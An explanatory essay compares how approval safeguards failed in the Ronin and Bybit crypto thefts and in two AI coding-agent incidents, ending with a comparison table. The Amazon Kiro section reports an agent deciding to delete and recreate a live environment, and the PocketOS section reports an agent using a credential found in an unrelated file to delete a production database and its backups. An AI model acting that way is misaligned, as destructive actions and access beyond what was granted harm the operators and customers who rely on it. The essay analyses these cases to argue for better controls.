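Ronin is a network for moving digital money in and out of the online game Axie Infinity. In 2022 its "bridge" to another network held customers' deposits and released them on request. Nine computers called validators approved these transactions, and each withdrawal needed signatures from five of them.

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators, so it couldn't approve a withdrawal by itself. Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game, controlled another. In November 2021, the DAO temporarily allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf to help with heavy transaction load. Halborn, a security company, reports that the arrangement ended the following month but that nobody revoked the permission.

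On 23 March 2022, an attacker who controlled Sky Mavis's four validators used the leftover permission to get a fifth signature. The attacker took 173,600 ether, a cryptocurrency, and 25.5 million USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar, in two withdrawals. Fortune (2022) put the total at about $622 million. Ronin's *Community Alert* says the company discovered the theft six days later, after a customer reported that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

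The signatures proved only that five validators' keys had approved the withdrawals, not that five organisations had agreed or that any person had looked at the request. A test that compared only names and keys would have found five different names and keys.

To estimate roughly how much protection the permission removed, suppose the validators Sky Mavis didn't run belonged to five separate organisations. Suppose also that an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into any given organisation, independently of the others, and that a break-in exposes all of that organisation's keys.

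| Who can use the nine keys | Chance that an attacker can collect five signatures |
|---|---|
| Nine organisations, with one key each | About 1 in 80 million |
| Sky Mavis with four, and five others with one each | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Sky Mavis with four, plus permission to use a fifth | About 1 in 100 |

The 1% is only an illustration, and the pattern doesn't depend on it. Most of the protection was gone before anyone granted the permission, because one company held four keys. The permission removed nearly all of the rest, although the formal rule still required five of nine keys.

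The permission had no automatic end date, so someone had to remove it when the arrangement ended in December, and nobody did. If it had expired at the end of the year, the attacker would have needed to take over another organisation's validator.

After the theft, Ronin raised the requirement from five signatures to eight, according to its statement, which ChainCatcher reposted. This would have stopped an attacker with five signatures, but it also let two unavailable validators halt every withdrawal. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) reports a plan to expand the network to 100 validators. More validators help only if different organisations control them. If one company ran 60 of the 100, it could still satisfy a simple-majority rule by itself.

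### What Bybit's signers approved

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept much of its customers' money in a "cold wallet", whose keys stay offline. The wallet used multi-signature software from Safe, and at least three authorised people had to sign each transaction.

On 21 February 2025, Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarises his account, in which every signer saw the correct address on the screen. The transaction they signed changed the program controlling the sending wallet and gave an attacker control of the money.

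*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, and calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which speaks for the wallet's provider, describes the transaction used in the theft as malicious and disguised.

Several people with separate keys approved the same transaction, so reaching the quorum didn't require a leftover permission, as it had at Ronin. Their signatures proved that each had approved the data that went through, but not that any of them knew what it would do. Action binding worked as designed, because it ties a signature to the data and not to what the signer sees on the screen.

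Adding signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same display, because one false description can mislead ten people as easily as three. But each signer had a second source of information, the small hardware device used to sign. An analyst quoted by Communications of the ACM said that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. This may have been a habit, since the transfer was routine, but there is no record of how carefully they had checked earlier ones. Telling signers to look at the device isn't enough by itself either, because if it shows a long string of code, few people can tell whether they are moving money or handing over control of the wallet.

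Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* recommends that signers check the raw data as well as the display. If each of three signers did this properly one time in five, independently of the others, at least one would catch a disguised transaction 49% of the time, which is much better than no checks but still poor protection for more than a billion dollars.

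The missing safeguard was a description of the transaction that didn't depend on the wallet's display. A separate program could decode the data and show each signer a plain statement such as "this changes who controls the wallet". A fixed rule would be stronger. For requests meant only to move money between the company's own wallets, the gate could refuse any that did something else, however many people had signed. Changes to the wallet's program would then need a separate, slower approval.

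### AI agents at Amazon and PocketOS

Amazon disputes parts of the reporting on a more recent case involving Kiro, its AI coding agent. In December 2025, an engineer was using Kiro on a live system at AWS, the company's cloud business. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working in. The disruption that followed lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon said it affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, according to TechTarget.

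The account of the missing approval comes from unnamed employees who spoke to the *Financial Times*. As The Decoder summarises it, a change like this would normally need a second person's approval. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their users and gave them the same permissions, so the agent could make the change without that approval.

Amazon's reply supports part of this account. The company said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and blamed user error rather than the AI. It also said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and that a person using any other tool could have caused the same problem. The employees described at least two such outages, but Amazon acknowledged only one.

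Both accounts point to excessive permissions, but neither establishes what the engineer did. If Kiro asked for authorisation, the engineer may have read the request and agreed, or approved it out of habit. If an earlier setting had turned the prompts off, the engineer may have had nothing to approve. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that an agent can inherit a person's exemption from review, but it isn't evidence of approval fatigue.

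The outages did little harm compared with the other cases, but one senior employee called them "entirely foreseeable". AWS lacked a gate that checked the action regardless of the engineer's permissions. It called the cause user error but later introduced mandatory peer review and other measures, which suggests that it saw a gap in its controls.

According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that only one of its retail business's outages in early 2026 involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A rule requiring agents to get a person's approval would not have prevented the outage, because a person carried out the action. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

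A similar-looking incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, had a different cause. In April 2026 an AI coding agent had a problem with its login details while working in a test environment. It found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database. The hosting provider, Railway, kept the backups on the same storage volume, so the deletion erased them too. The most recent usable restore point was months old, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*.

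Railway's system didn't require approval for the deletion at PocketOS, so there was no approval to waive. Mondaq's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, a legal commentary, reports that Railway has since added a delay before deletions. A delay gives people time to notice a mistake, but it protects the data only if someone receives an alert and can cancel the deletion.

### The cases side by side

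The table leaves out PocketOS, which had neither a quorum nor an exception.

| Case | Normal rule | What weakened it | Harm | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2003–2006 | A senior official certifies each demand for records | Letters that claimed urgency and promised subpoenas | Phone records obtained without legal process | A complete log and an outside reviewer with power to stop the practice |
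| Vanderbilt, 2017 | The nurse takes the prescribed drug from the patient's list | An override that opened a search for other drugs | A patient's death | An override tied to the prescription, and monitoring of the patient |
| Ronin, 2022 | Five of nine validators sign | One company held four keys and could still use a fifth | About $622 million stolen | Automatic expiry of the temporary permission |
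| Bybit, 2025 | At least three people sign | All the signers relied on a false display | More than $1.4 billion stolen | An independent description of what they were signing |
| Amazon, 2025 | A second person approves the change | The agent had an engineer's broad permissions | A 13-hour outage of one service | A gate that applied whatever the engineer's permissions |

A larger quorum would have fixed few of these problems. It would have stopped the attacker at Ronin, who had only five signatures, but not the theft at Bybit. At the FBI, a second signature from someone in the same unit might have changed little, since even agents with doubts kept signing. A second nurse at Vanderbilt would have had a good chance of noticing the wrong drug, but only if that nurse had read the label rather than just confirmed that the patient needed a sedative.
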